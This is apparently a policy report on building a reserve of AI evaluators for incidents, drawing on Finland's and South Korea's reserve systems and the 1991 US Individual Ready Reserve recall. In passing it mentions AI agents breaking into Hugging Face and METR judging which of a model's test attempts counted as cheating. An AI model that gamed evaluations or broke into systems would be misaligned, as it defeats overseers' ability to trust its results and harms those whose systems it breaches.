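Finland deals with double counting before a crisis begins. Under section 89 of the Conscription Act, an employer can apply to have a key employee left out of wartime service where this serves the public or military interest, an arrangement Finns call a VAP reservation. *Valiokunnan mietintö PuVM 2/2024 vp* (2024), a report by the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee on faster call-ups for border security, describes it as a way for companies and other organisations to secure critical staff in a crisis.

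Suppose a roster has 200 evaluators, and AI companies and government institutes apply to keep 120 of them (again, invented numbers). If officials grant every request, the reserve has only 80 people, and it is better to learn that in advance than on the first day of an incident.

Officials could also refuse some requests. An AI company would have reason to request exemptions for its entire safety team, since it might need them all if its own model went wrong. But a blanket exemption would make them unavailable even when the incident was at another developer, as in the Hugging Face breach. A reservation that applied only to incidents involving the employer's own models would work better, although it would not solve the problem of rivals seeing each other's secrets.

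Employers who fail to apply have less protection in an emergency. Serious harm to the employer is a ground for exemption from an ordinary refresher exercise, but not from an urgent one ordered by the president, for which the list of grounds is shorter.

### Drones in the southeast

Two drones crashed in southern Finland on March 29, 2026 (Hubenko, 2026, *Finland reports drone crashes, alleges territorial violation*). By early April, a total of four combat drones had been found in the southeast. The authorities believed the drones had strayed into Finland during Ukrainian attacks on Russian ports and oil terminals, and thought more wreckage might lie in hard-to-reach places. The air force and navy increased their patrols, which put a heavy strain on regular personnel.

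Twenty-two days after the first crashes, on April 20, the military announced that it would call up reservists to help watch over Finland's territory. Häkkänen said it was the first call-up of reservists for this kind of mission, according to Polskie Radio's *Finland calls up reservists after combat drones found near Russian strike routes* (2026). The call-ups were officially refresher exercises.

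Reservists normally get at least three months' notice of an exercise, but the law allows less if they agree. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the Defence Forces said the people they were calling up had already agreed to come at short notice. The Defence Forces can compel hundreds of thousands of people to serve, but they used volunteers for this small peacetime emergency. That makes the call-up a closer precedent for an evaluator reserve than any of Finland's plans for war.

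It is hard to judge how well it worked from the military's announcements. The Defence Forces said the number of people and the length of their service would depend on need, and kept the tasks, places and dates secret. The 22 days include the time taken to recognise that the drones were a continuing problem and decide what to do, so they do not show how long a reservist took to get from the call to useful work.

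The security expert Charly Salonius-Pasternak criticized the design because Finland did not originally set up its reserve to support long peacetime operations, and most regular personnel spend their time training conscripts instead of patrolling. Militarnyi's *Finland Called Up Reservists to Help Secure Borders Due to Drone Activity* reports his criticism, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

An evaluator reserve could easily have the same weakness. The permanent staff of an AI institute would probably run the refresher exercises, and would also lead the response to an incident. In a long incident they would have to stop training reservists just as they were using up the ones they had. AI incidents may also occur steadily, a few at a time. OpenAI alone had to stop some of its work twice between July and October 2026, both times over events far smaller than a war.

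### How fast, and for how long

Finland has a quicker procedure that does not depend on consent. Since 2016 the president has been able to order reservists to an exercise without the usual notice when Finland's security urgently requires it. In 2024 the government asked parliament to extend this power to border security, mainly because it feared that Russia would direct large numbers of migrants to the border.

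Even so, the Defence Committee expected a unit to need a few days after the order to assemble with its equipment. Reservists need some of that time to arrange their affairs and travel. Evaluators might not need to travel, but they would have to hand over their ordinary work and collect secure equipment, so a few days is still a sensible estimate. A reserve that took that long to assemble would have been too slow to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but quick enough for the investigation that followed.

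The committee also compared reservists with other ways of reinforcing the Border Guard, which has about 3,000 professionals:

| Source of extra people | How many | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent staff | About 2,500 | Well over 30 years |
| Former border guards who have volunteered to return | 300 | Two weeks (target) |
| Frontex, the European Union's border agency | About 50 sent in late 2023 | Five days, once it accepts a request |
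| Reservists called by the fast procedure | Depends on need | A few days |

The 30-year figure assumes that hiring continues under present conditions. It favors the reserve partly because the Border Guard has to train its own staff. An AI institute with enough money could hire experienced evaluators from companies and universities in much less time.

The former border guards are the group in the table most like the evaluators, since they are volunteers who used to do the job for a living. The committee thought they were too few and too widely scattered to handle more than very limited problems. Distance would matter less for evaluators, who could read transcripts remotely if the developer allowed it, so a pool of former staff from the AI Security Institute or METR might be more useful than the Finnish example suggests. Its members would need to have left recently.

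For border duty, Finland would call first on people who had finished their service within the past eight years and those who had received the necessary training since their service. Eight years may be reasonable for checking identity papers or directing traffic, but an evaluator who stopped work eight years before the 2026 incidents would have last tested a model in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

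The committee wanted the Border Guard to ask its reservists straight away who would be willing to come. If it called those people first, it could assemble units sooner and would have fewer requests for exemption to process. But the committee doubted that volunteers alone would be enough, especially if few came forward, because a unit needs people in many different jobs. A team of evaluators does too, since volunteers who can read transcripts cannot replace someone who knows how to run the model safely.

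Each urgent order lasts at most 30 days. The authorities can issue another. The committee accepted this because a fixed limit would let an opponent wait until the reservists had gone home. It thought anyone was very unlikely to serve more than 30 days in a row, since people need rest and units normally rotate. OpenAI and its outside evaluators took 36 days to publish their reports after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Under Finnish rules, an investigation of that length would need either a second order or a new team for the last six days, and the new team would have to learn the case first.

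Border reservists also have limited powers. They work under the direct supervision of a professional border guard and have no access to official registers. These precautions are sensible around guns and handcuffs, but the number of reservists who can work depends on how many professionals are available to supervise them. Evaluators would need supervision too, but they could do very little without access to the records.

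### Signals specialists and other civilian experts

The Finnish army assigns some reservists to communications, computing and medical posts because of what they do in civilian life, rather than trying to teach every skill itself. The government expects to need more such people as military work becomes more technical. An evaluator reserve would also depend on the skills its members gain in civilian jobs.

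A reservist who maintains a telephone company's network for a living should arrive at a communications post with current technical knowledge and mainly need practice on the military's own systems. Similarly, evaluators who already know how models behave in general would still need to learn how a particular developer stores its logs and runs its tests.

The army can close that gap because it owns the networks and can let reservists practise on them. A government with an evaluator reserve would not own the systems its reservists needed to learn, so it would have to persuade developers to provide realistic copies or require them to by law. Otherwise the refresher exercises would use older or publicly available models, and reservists would see the real systems for the first time during an incident.

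Finland's faster border call-up is meant for trouble at the border, not as a direct response to a cyber-attack. The committee's report mentions cyber-attacks only as a possible cause of such trouble. The procedure therefore offers little guidance on when a purely technical emergency is serious enough to call people away from their jobs.

When the government raised the age limit for all reservists, it considered two narrower reforms. One would have kept only people with special skills beyond the old limit. Ministers rejected it partly because a detailed list of skills would go out of date as the military's needs changed. The other would have relied on volunteers, who lack reservists' right to take leave from work and whom ministers did not expect to be enough on their own. An evaluator reserve would consist entirely of specialist volunteers, so it would face both problems. Its managers would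 need the power to revise the list of specialties without new legislation, and its members would need a legal right to take leave when called.

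## South Korea: short yearly training and a smaller part-time reserve

South Korea calls up most of its reservists every year, but only for a few days, and former conscripts leave the reserve after eight years. A much smaller group of volunteer reservists trains for at least two weeks a year. The government wants to expand this volunteer reserve more than tenfold by 2040, which raises the question of how much a few days of training a year can achieve.

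### Eight years in the reserve, six with training

Ordinary soldiers join the reserve when they finish active service, and officers stay in it until the retirement age for their rank, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020). The reserve has about 2.56 million members.

A reservist's training depends on how long ago he left the army and whether he has a wartime unit, according to the Asia Business Daily's *March Reserve Forces Start... Dongmicham Reserve Forces Also Charged Training Participation Fee* (2025). During the first four years, a reservist with a wartime unit does "Type I" training for three days and two nights. A reservist without one does four days of "Type II" training and goes home each evening. In the fifth and sixth years, reservists train locally, spending one eight-hour day on basic training and 12 hours over two days on plans for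 defending their area. They do no training in the last two years.

A reservist with a wartime unit therefore trains for a total of 18 days, and a reservist without one trains for 22. Students train less. Most student and staff reservists at Jeonbuk National University (전북대학교) train for one eight-hour day, according to its notice *예비군 훈련일 확인 및 훈련일 변경 신청 안내* (2026).

An ordinary Finnish soldier can owe up to 80 days of reserve training, spread over more than four decades. South Korea trains its reservists more often and stops much earlier. Frequent training would also suit evaluators, since the systems they test change every few months. A fixed end date would suit them less, because a member who still tests models for a living may be more useful in the ninth year than in the first.

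*예비전력정책서* (국방부, 2025), the defence ministry's reserve policy for 2026 to 2040, sets out the rules on absence. A reservist who misses Type I training once without an excuse faces a criminal complaint. For Type II, the authorities schedule up to three sessions a year and file a complaint after the third unexcused absence. The ministry wants a single rule for both, based on the stricter one.

Some reservists can also avoid training legally. The state excuses people in certain occupations from some or all training, and from local call-ups in a disaster, so that government and other public services keep running. The ministry is reviewing which occupations should still be exempt. It also wants to stop reservists from postponing training until their time in the reserve runs out.

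Finland handles such exemptions one key employee at a time. Exempting a whole occupation takes less paperwork, but it could empty a reserve of evaluators, because nearly all qualified people work in the same few occupations.

### Less than a third of the minimum wage

In 2026 reservists began receiving a participation allowance for local training. They get 10,000 won for basic training and another 10,000 won for area-defence training, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mobilization Training Allowances Raised... Up to 95,000 Won* (2026). In 2025 they received only 6,000 won towards transport.

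The minimum wage in 2026 is 10,320 won an hour. The ministry aims to match it by 2030 and has calculated what that would cost for each kind of training, counting both Type I and Type II as 32 hours:

| Training | Allowance in 2026 | Pay at the 2026 minimum wage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 95,000 won | 330,240 won | 29% |
| Type II | 50,000 won | 330,240 won | 15% |
| Local (years 5 and 6) | 20,000 won | 206,400 won | 10% |
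| Students | 10,000 won | 82,560 won | 12% |

The largest of these allowances is worth about $72. Meals are extra, and some reservists also get travel money.

Kim Dong-young, a 28-year-old reservist, received 72,000 won for four days of training in 2025. At the minimum wage, Kim would have earned about 281,000 won. Kim told The Korea Times that the payment barely covered fuel for the commute. Han Jun-gu, a photojournalist who got about 13,000 won a day, said the ministry would be better off paying nothing at all.

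Han's remark is relevant to a reserve that plans to pay its members little. An evaluator might work three days unpaid as a public service, yet feel insulted by a token fee. But Han attended under threat of prosecution, and volunteers may feel differently.

In January 2026 the presidential chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, told the ministry to explore raising mobilisation pay to at least the minimum wage. The ministry's plan would raise the Type I allowance to 150,000 won in 2027 and by about 60,000 won a year after that.

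The ministry has missed a target like this before. In the 2020 white paper, it planned to pay 91,000 won for mobilisation training by 2022. It was still paying 82,000 won in 2025 and did not pass the target until 2026. The 2027 budget, which the National Assembly passed on December 2, provides for another increase, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026).

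South Korea could underpay its reservists for years because attendance was compulsory. A voluntary reserve that underpaid its members would probably have lost them by the second exercise.

### Too few days, too few specialists

The ministry acknowledges persistent complaints that three or four days of training a year are too few. It calls local training perfunctory and the conditions for it poor. It also concedes that reservists without a wartime unit get only limited preparation, though they could be called up at any time in a war.

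The reserve has 2.56 million people, but too few with the right ranks and specialties. For certain ranks, the ministry can fill fewer than 70% of wartime posts, even after assigning people from lower ranks, and can match fewer than half to someone with the right specialty.

Fewer young men are reaching military age, so the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expects the total number of reservists to fall to about 1.5 million in 2034 and 900,000 in 2046.

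Reservists may also lack modern equipment when they arrive. The battalions that would supply wartime replacements have only 26% of their essential weapons, and the ministry puts their modernisation rate at 10%. The ministry worries that old equipment could make reservists less willing to report for duty and less effective once they do. Evaluators kept waiting for computing power or access to a model might react the same way.

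Part of the ministry's response is to make better use of the existing training days, without lengthening the yearly training. It plans to spend more of Type II training on each person's wartime job and to have local reservists train alongside regular troops. In March, Halldale's *South Korea Upgrades Reservist Training With VR* (2026) described a programme that includes virtual reality, laser equipment for mock battles and drone drills.

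The ministry is also letting more people choose their own training dates. The army has tried this for Type II and basic training and plans to offer it everywhere from 2028. Busy evaluators would surely want the same. It would work well for lessons they can take alone but badly for team drills, because people who pick their own dates train with whoever else was free that day.

Future reservists may also start with less training. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, June 2026) reported a proposal to cut rank-and-file service from 18 months to 10. A refresher can restore only what someone has already learned, so the same three days a year might then achieve less.

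### The part-time standing reserve

In 2014 the army began calling up a few reserve officers for up to 30 days a year. They held posts in units that would depend heavily on reservists in a war. The scheme has since grown into what the ministry calls the standing reserve, which also takes ordinary soldiers. Its members are volunteers, and most have other jobs.

| Year | Size of the part-time reserve |
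|---|---|
| 2014 | 79 |
| 2020 | 1,769 |
| 2025 | 3,700 |
| 2027 | 7,000 (budgeted) |
| 2030 | 16,000 (planned) |
| 2035 | 30,000 (planned) |
| 2040 | 50,000 (planned) |

The Korea Herald calls the 7,000 posts "full-time", but 이데일리's *상비예비군 7000명으로 확대…하사 초봉 月300만원 추진* (2026) uses the Korean name for the part-time standing reserve.

In 2025 the part-time reserve had 3,500 short-term posts of 15 to 30 days a year and 200 long-term posts of up to 180 days. The ministry wants all short-term members to serve 30 days a year, and tried this with about 320 of them in 2025. Members on this schedule train two days a month, mostly at weekends. They also join the ordinary three-day exercise and serve an extra day before and after it, which leaves one of the 30 days spare.

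In 2025 the ministry paid short-term members 100,000 won for a weekday and 150,000 won for a weekend day. It plans to pay everyone 150,000 won a day by 2027 and later to match the going rate for construction labourers. A volunteer who serves 30 days at 150,000 won earns 4.5 million won, or about $3,400. For the same money, the ministry could pay the 2026 Type I allowance to 47 ordinary reservists. It evidently values a well-trained volunteer in an important post much more than one more reservist with three days' training.

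The best evidence for this is an army analysis from 2018 and 2019, which the Ministry of National Defense summarised in the 2020 white paper. The army found that using part-time officers cut the time needed to prepare for combat from 75 hours to 59 and raised combat power by 13%.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The army assessed its own scheme, and the summary does not explain how the army measured combat power. The scheme also both selected particular officers and gave them more practice, so the units might have done nearly as well with the same officers and fewer days of practice.

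The 16-hour saving is easier to understand. Officers who visit a unit every month know where its equipment is and who is missing, so they can organise the people who come once a year. A core group of evaluators could similarly keep accounts, clearances and testing software ready to use. Even so, the army's units needed almost two and a half days to get ready.

An evaluator reserve with 600 person-days of training a year could train 200 people for three days each or 20 people for 30 days each. South Korea has kept both kinds of reservist, and an evaluator reserve could too, for example by training ten people for 30 days each and another 100 for three. The ten would run the response, and the others would mostly read transcripts.

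### Does the standing reserve prove that three days are too few?

The ministry presents the standing reserve as a way to keep units ready for combat. By contrasting the volunteers' 30 days with the three or four that other reservists get, it comes close to admitting that a few days are not enough.

But South Korea also needs the volunteers because its full-time forces are shrinking, from 560,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025. The ministry wants standing reservists to fill some of the posts that regular soldiers are leaving, and those jobs would require more than three days a year even if the ordinary reserve worked well.

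The ministry also wants the volunteers to fill key posts, including as commanders and operators of major equipment. Its plans are therefore better evidence that a few days of training is too little for leaders and technical specialists than that it is too little for riflemen.

Many evaluators keep in practice at work, unlike an artillery officer with an office job, so three days a year might be enough for them even though they are technical specialists. Members who have moved into management or teaching would need something closer to the South Korean volunteers' 30 days.

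### Volunteers who do not always turn up

The standing reserve is more like an evaluator reserve than the compulsory reserve is, because its members choose to join. It is therefore discouraging that the ministry lists low participation among the standing reserve's problems, along with low pay and a shortage of eligible former officers. In 2025 a short-term volunteer already earned more for one weekday than an ordinary reservist did for all of Type I training.

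Until now the ministry has selected members for one year at a time. It wants terms of several years, and it planned to introduce attendance incentives and penalties in 2026. Longer terms would also help an evaluator reserve, because the time spent on vetting and joint training would be lost if a member left after a year.

The law has allowed up to 5,000 short-term and 700 long-term members, far more than the 3,700 in 2025. The ministry plans to abolish the limit, but that alone will not attract volunteers. By late May 2026 the army was already on its third supplementary recruitment round of the year for long-term posts, according to 국방부's *'26년 육군 장기 상비예비군(비상근예비군) 3차 수시모집 및 선발 공고* (2026). It sought 17 people, mostly for a handful of units around Seoul. Some of those vacancies may be new posts or ordinary turnover, but the reserve now needs about 3,300 more members for 2027, nearly as many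 as it had built up since 2014.

### The pandemic pause

South Korea suspended reserve training during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Asia Business Daily's *Targeting 2.8 Million People... Strengthening Security Education on North Korea Realities* dates the suspension from December 2019. December 2019 is too early for a pandemic measure, so it is presumably when the last normal training year ended.

The pause created something close to a natural experiment, because people missed training they would otherwise have had. Researchers could compare a soldier who left the army just before the pause, and so missed his first refreshers, with one who left several years later and trained every year. If both took the same shooting test equally long after leaving the army and scored about the same, the early refreshers had probably done little for the second soldier's shooting.

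The records might make this comparison possible. The 2020 white paper describes a computer system that tracks reservists through training at the new centres, from arrival to evaluation and departure. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the tests and for conscripts whose original training the pandemic disrupted. In its 2025 policy document, the ministry calls for better training but cites no measurement of what reservists lost during the pause.

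The ministry did carry over online teaching from the pandemic. Reservists had rated their remote lessons highly, so in 2024 it offered online lessons to those in their sixth year. They could study enemy threats, defence procedures, first aid, and protection against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on a phone or computer. Anyone who finished the lessons could skip two hours of a six-hour session.

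High satisfaction is weak evidence of learning, since reservists may have liked the lessons just because they could stay at home. Online lessons would probably suit evaluators better than soldiers because evaluators do much of their work on computers. A member could learn about a new kind of cheating from old transcripts, then take a test on transcripts that come without explanations.

Even a careful study of the pause would measure how much soldiers forget, not how quickly an evaluator's knowledge goes out of date.

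### Recruiting people for what they do at work

A reserve of civilian computer specialists would be a closer model for evaluators than an army division. The ministry counts cyber-attacks among the growing threats to South Korea and calls cyber defence an essential national task. But none of the ten projects in its reserve policy to 2040 is a civilian cyber reserve.

The closest match among its recent recruitment drives is one for drone specialists. In May 2026 the Marine Corps advertised eight part-time posts in 국방부's *'26년 해병대 장·단기 상비예비군 수시(2차)모집 및 선발 공고* (2026). Applicants had to be military veterans and show a connection with drones, which could be a licence, experience in a military drone unit, a job in the drone industry or a place in a university drone department. Ordinary soldiers could apply up to the age of 40, long after their compulsory reserve service had ended.

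The ministry is also teaching drone skills itself. It planned to give 200 long-term reservists the chance to earn a drone licence in 2026 and 500 in 2027. In November, *강신철 국방장관 "예비전력이 핵심전력"… 드론 예비군 부대 100개로* (오, 2026) reported a plan to expand the number of drone reserve units to 100. Eight experienced marines can fill few of the places in those units, so the ministry will almost certainly have to train most of the operators.

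An evaluator reserve would have to rely much more on recruiting people who already have the skills, and those skills would be harder to check. The Marine Corps can accept a drone licence or a letter from an employer, but a letter from an AI company would be weak evidence of how well someone reads transcripts. The reserve's managers would have to set their own test, perhaps using records from a past incident, and repeat it every year or so.

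## The American recall of 1991 and what former soldiers had forgotten

In January 1991 the US Army recalled about 20,000 former soldiers for the Gulf War. Most had returned to civilian life within the past year, and few had trained since. The Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn, tested and questioned thousands of them. In 1993 it tested a smaller group, some of whom had been out of the Army for more than ten years. These studies measure how much former soldiers forget and how quickly they can relearn it, while South Korea's policy to 2040 cites no measurement of what its reservists lost when training stopped.

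### A reserve that mostly did not train

The recalled soldiers belonged to the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of people who have left the forces but still owe part of their service. American recruits take on an eight-year obligation, so someone who leaves after three years may spend the other five in this pool. Its members belong to no unit, and the Army can call them up individually to fill gaps or replace casualties.

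In the late 1980s the Army could require members with urgently needed skills to train for up to 15 days a year, but it did not use that power, according to *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. Training was voluntary, and only 4% of the pool's 293,000 members received any in fiscal year 1988.

If a reserve of evaluators kept a roster but skipped its exercises, at least the members who no longer test models at work would be in much the same position as the former soldiers recalled in 1991.

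### Seventeen thousand people in two weeks

The president authorised the recall on January 18, 1991. The Army ordered 20,277 people to report on January 31, and 17,306 of them (85%) did, according to *Mobilization of the Army's Individual Ready Reserve* (O'Connor, 1992). About 1,400 did not get their first orders because the Army had the wrong address. If none of those 1,400 reported, bad addresses would account for nearly half of those who failed to report. The poor records are not surprising, since each of the pool's career managers looked after an average of 3,500 people.

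The Army called only people it classed as recently trained, meaning they had left active duty or a drilling unit within the previous 12 months. O'Connor thought this rule let in the wrong people. Of the 4,013 soldiers who moved from active duty into the pool in October 1991, 27% had left early for reasons such as pregnancy, family hardship, physical problems or poor performance. The rule treated a recruit who had failed to adapt to Army life and gone home after a few months the same as someone who had just finished a full enlistment.

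*The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm* (Terry, Evans and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 2,641 recalled infantrymen. They had an average of just under seven days between receiving their orders and reporting for duty, followed by ten days of refresher training. That is about 17 days, not counting paperwork. Evaluators who took that long would have missed all of OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026.

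Steinberg (1991), in *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up*, analysed questionnaires from 3,051 recalled soldiers at seven bases, most of whom answered shortly before they left for their new units. Of these soldiers, 61% had reacted negatively when they got their notices, 89% had civilian jobs, and 60% expected their income to fall.

Money doesn't seem to explain the soldiers' discontent, because those who expected to lose income were no more negative than those who expected to gain. Attitudes were more closely related to whether soldiers had liked their last Army job and felt technically ready to do it again. Pay might matter more in a voluntary reserve, where people who would lose money can refuse. The survey missed everyone who never reported and those who had already left for medical or hardship reasons, so it probably understates the discontent.

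In their written comments, soldiers complained most about disorganisation. One described 2,500 people going through the same processing stations in single file.

### What the infantrymen still knew

Wisher, Sabol, Sukenik and Kern (1991) carried out the main study of what the recalled soldiers had forgotten. They combined personnel records with test scores for 6,390 soldiers from seven bases, and compared people who had been out of the Army for different lengths of time. Evans (1992) summarises the study in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*.

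Job knowledge, as measured by written tests, faded mostly within the first six months, while weapons skills declined mostly after ten months. Tank crews and combat engineers had lost more than infantrymen, mechanics and supply staff. The best predictor of how much a soldier had lost was an earlier score on the Army's test of job skills. Soldiers' own opinions of their skills also predicted their performance well.

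Evans followed one company of 241 infantrymen through their ten days of refresher training and found "little apparent decay in their basic skills". In the rifle test, 75.5% qualified at the first attempt. After three more attempts, all but four of the 204 men with recorded scores had qualified. Terry and colleagues report that recalled infantrymen did better than new trainees with a light machine gun, averaging 26.06 hits to the trainees' 21.63.

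These results are less impressive than they look, because the company took the machine-gun test on the fifth day of refresher training and the rifle test on the sixth. The men may have forgotten a good deal and relearned it by then. The fitness test was the only one they took without preparation, and just 51% of those who attempted every part passed. That pass rate is also hard to interpret, since the test began at 5 a.m. in near-freezing weather and most of the men Evans spoke to had slept for about four hours.

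The company's rifle scores do show that the date a soldier left the Army can be a poor guide to skill. Men who had been in the reserve for less than ten months averaged 26.9 hits out of 40, and those who had been in it longer averaged 25.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Evans got a clearer result by grouping the men according to when they had last qualified with a rifle:

| Last qualified | Soldiers | Average hits (23 needed to pass) |
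|---|---|---|
| Within the past year | 142 | 27.1 |
| One to two years earlier | 37 | 26.2 |
| More than two years earlier | 25 | 22.2 |

The last group averaged just below the pass mark. Since the Army had recalled only people who had left within the past year, most of these men must have gone without a rifle test for a year or more while they were still serving. The same problem could easily go unnoticed in a roster of evaluators. Someone who left an AI company last month may have spent the previous two years managing other people's tests, so the roster should record when each member last personally tested a model.

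### Five days with the combat engineers

In the summer of 1993 the Army held a trial mobilisation at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, with 126 volunteers from the Individual Ready Reserve. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) uses the exercise to examine who could relearn an old job in a few days.

Of the 126 volunteers, 27 were carpenters and masons, whom the researchers left out of the main analysis because the group was small and its testing conditions were inadequate. The other 99 were combat engineers, who build bridges, lay mines and handle explosives. The main analysis covers the 76 engineers who completed most of the training and had nearly complete records. Of these, 70 had aptitude scores, and only 67 had the further information that one statistical model needed.

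Half of the 76 volunteers had served at least one full tour of active duty. The other half came from the National Guard and Army Reserve, and their only active duty was three to nine months of entry training. The volunteers had been away from active duty for between seven months and more than ten years.

The retraining course lasted five days, which ran from 4:30 in the morning until 10 at night. The engineers spent the first two days on fitness, rifle shooting and general soldiering, and the other three on tasks such as priming explosives and removing mines. Before each engineering task, instructors invited anyone who still felt proficient to take the test straight away. Few did, and most of them failed. For everyone else, an instructor demonstrated the steps, and the soldiers practised briefly and then took the test immediately.

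The researchers also gave a written test before and after the course, using two equivalent versions so that nobody saw the same questions twice. The average score rose from 62% to 74% on the engineering tasks the course covered, but only from 56.4% to 57.5% on the general soldiering tasks it covered. On material the course left out, the average stayed at 48%. The improvement therefore came from the training and not from practice at taking the test, but the training did not revive related knowledge that it didn't cover.

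Wisher and colleagues counted a score of 70% on the engineering questions as proficient. After the course, 75% of the engineers with a full tour reached it, compared with 53% of those with entry training only. Aptitude, as measured by the test American recruits take before enlisting, made a bigger difference. In the report's summary, 93% of those at or above the 50th percentile were proficient after training, against 47% of those below it. The second figure appears to be a mistake, since the detailed results show 17 out of 40, or about 43%. Those results also show who gained most:

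| Engineers | Number | Proficient before | Proficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 18 | 78% | 100% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Entry training only, higher aptitude | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Entry training only, lower aptitude | 22 | 9% | 36% |

The course most helped the higher-aptitude engineers with little experience. It barely helped the lower-aptitude engineers who had served a full tour, even though half of them were still below the pass mark at the end.

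Soldiers did better on the practical tests. Engineers with a full tour completed 85% of their tasks without any error or help, and those with only entry training completed 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. With coaching during the test, the two groups passed 97% and 94% of their tasks. Wisher and colleagues doubted that the soldiers who needed the most prompting could do the same task later without being taught again, because these soldiers tended to fail the written test afterwards. An evaluator who completes an exercise with an instructor's help may also be unable to repeat it later without more teaching.

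### Did time away really make no difference?

Wisher and colleagues found that time since active duty had no systematic effect on scores before or after the course. They concluded that the Army should stop choosing whom to recall by time away alone, and should consider first whether someone had completed a full tour, then aptitude, then time away.

The evidence that time away doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence that aptitude does. Some of the groups were tiny once the engineers were divided by experience, aptitude and time away. Among higher-aptitude engineers with entry training only, those away for two years or less did 98% of their tasks without error or help, against 87% for those away for more than four years. Only 12 people had that combination of aptitude and experience, so even a real decline could have failed to reach statistical significance. In the model based on 67 engineers,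 months away did help to predict written scores after training.

The sample may also have favoured people who remembered more. Everyone had volunteered, and anyone still in the reserve after the eight-year obligation had chosen to stay. The researchers could not trace how much the National Guard and Army Reserve members had practised since entry training, so some recorded as away for years may have done the job at weekends.

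An earlier Army study shows how this kind of sample can mislead. In 1987 the Army commissioned research, for about $251,000, to train and test members of the Individual Ready Reserve in three kinds of job and retest them after two, six or twelve months. The plan required 120 people for the twelve-month tests, but GAO found that only 13 had taken them. The contractor's early analysis suggested that skills improved with time, which GAO considered questionable. The apparent improvement may have arisen because the people willing to come back after a year were the most capable to begin with.

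### Fast forgetting and fast relearning

The 1991 study found that job knowledge fades within months, but in the 1993 exercise the length of a soldier's absence seemed to matter little. Both findings could hold if most of the loss happens in the first six months, because people who have been away for one year and people who have been away for five would then start retraining from much the same point. Every engineer in the 1993 exercise had been off active duty for at least seven months, so the comparison would not have shown a steep early decline.

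The engineers had forgotten some of what they had learned. Only 38% of the 76 were proficient on the written test before the course, and those who had only entry training scored well below soldiers who had just finished it. But many of the engineers were able to recover the lost knowledge within a few days on the course. A planner needs to know both how much reservists forget and how quickly they can relearn it.

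How much soldiers forget also depends on the type of work. Infantrymen did well in Evans' study partly because they were using basic skills they had practised for years, in a field where the 1991 study found less decay. Combat engineers were in a field where it found more decay, and their tasks required them to remember many steps in order.

Wisher and colleagues warn against applying their results beyond step-by-step procedures. An instructor can see whether a soldier removes the safety pin at the right moment. METR had no comparable checklist for deciding which of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts counted as cheating. Later meta-analyses of skill decay cover a wider range of tasks, but the American recall by itself cannot show how long that kind of judgement lasts.

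The soldiers also returned to much the same equipment they had left. More than four-fifths of the company Evans followed had last qualified with the same model of rifle they used in the refresher course. An evaluator who has been away for a year would return to different AI models and probably different testing software. Retraining would have to teach new material as well as review the old, so five days may be too short.

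### Frequent refreshers or retraining at call-up

These results bear on how a reserve should spend its training budget. It can pay for regular refreshers for everyone, or retrain only the people it calls up, when it calls them. In *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options*, Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986) had already advised planners to consider their available time and resources, and how useful the other people they could mobilise would be.

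Suppose a reserve has 100 evaluators and gives each of them three days of refresher training a year, which takes 300 person-days. If it instead gave a five-day course only to the people it called up, and called up 20 people every second year, training would take an average of 50 person-days a year. The second plan takes a sixth of the training time, but it delays the response to every incident by five days.

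Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the job. The final reports on the Hugging Face breach took 36 days, so a team that spent the first five on retraining could still have contributed. It could not have helped with the earlier decision to restart the evaluations, which OpenAI made within two days. Retraining also requires instructors. The 1993 course had about one for every six students, so 20 evaluators would need three or four, and the people best qualified to teach would probably be working on the incident.

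The engineers' results suggest a way to combine the two plans. The reserve could give regular refreshers to a small group that must start work at once, and rely on retraining for people with substantial experience who relearn quickly. It would have to identify these people in advance. The 1991 study's best predictor was an earlier test score, which is a good reason to test every member on joining and keep the results. Asking people whether they feel ready is easier, but most of the engineers who thought they could pass without training were wrong.

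Retraining would be a poor plan for members who were weak to begin with. Nine of the 18 lower-aptitude engineers who had served a full tour were still not proficient after five very long days of retraining. A reserve would do better to find such people before an incident and either give them longer training or take them off the list.

### What happened to the refresher money

Regular refreshers work only if the money budgeted for them is spent on them, and the Army spent much of the Individual Ready Reserve's training money on other things. In fiscal year 1988 it budgeted $72 million to train these reservists for mobilisation. It moved almost $18 million of that elsewhere, mostly to train student officers and reservists in organised units. It spent more than $14 million of the remaining $54 million on activities it did not itself count as training, including support for marksmanship competitions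 and liaison work for the West Point military academy.

GAO worked out how few of the year's periods of paid duty went to train people the Army would need at once:

| Fiscal year 1988 | Number |
|---|---|
| Periods of paid duty | 16,410 |
| Less those that were not training | −2,205 |
| Less repeat training for the same people | −1,957 |
| Less training for people not needed in the first 30 days of a war | −4,246 |
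| People trained who would be needed in the first 30 days | 8,002 |

The Army expected to need about 115,000 of these reservists in those 30 days and had trained about 7% of that number that year. Almost 70% of the early vacancies were for the two lowest enlisted skill levels, yet officers received nearly half of the training. Officers needed professional courses for promotion and had to leave if they missed promotion twice. Lower-ranking reservists volunteered to train, but the Army turned some away for lack of money.

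An AI institute would face similar incentives. Funding for an unused reserve is easy to cut when this month's model tests are behind schedule, and members may prefer courses that help their careers over dull practice with an incident checklist. A separate budget would address only the first problem, so the institute would also need to publish how many of the people it expected to call first had trained that year.

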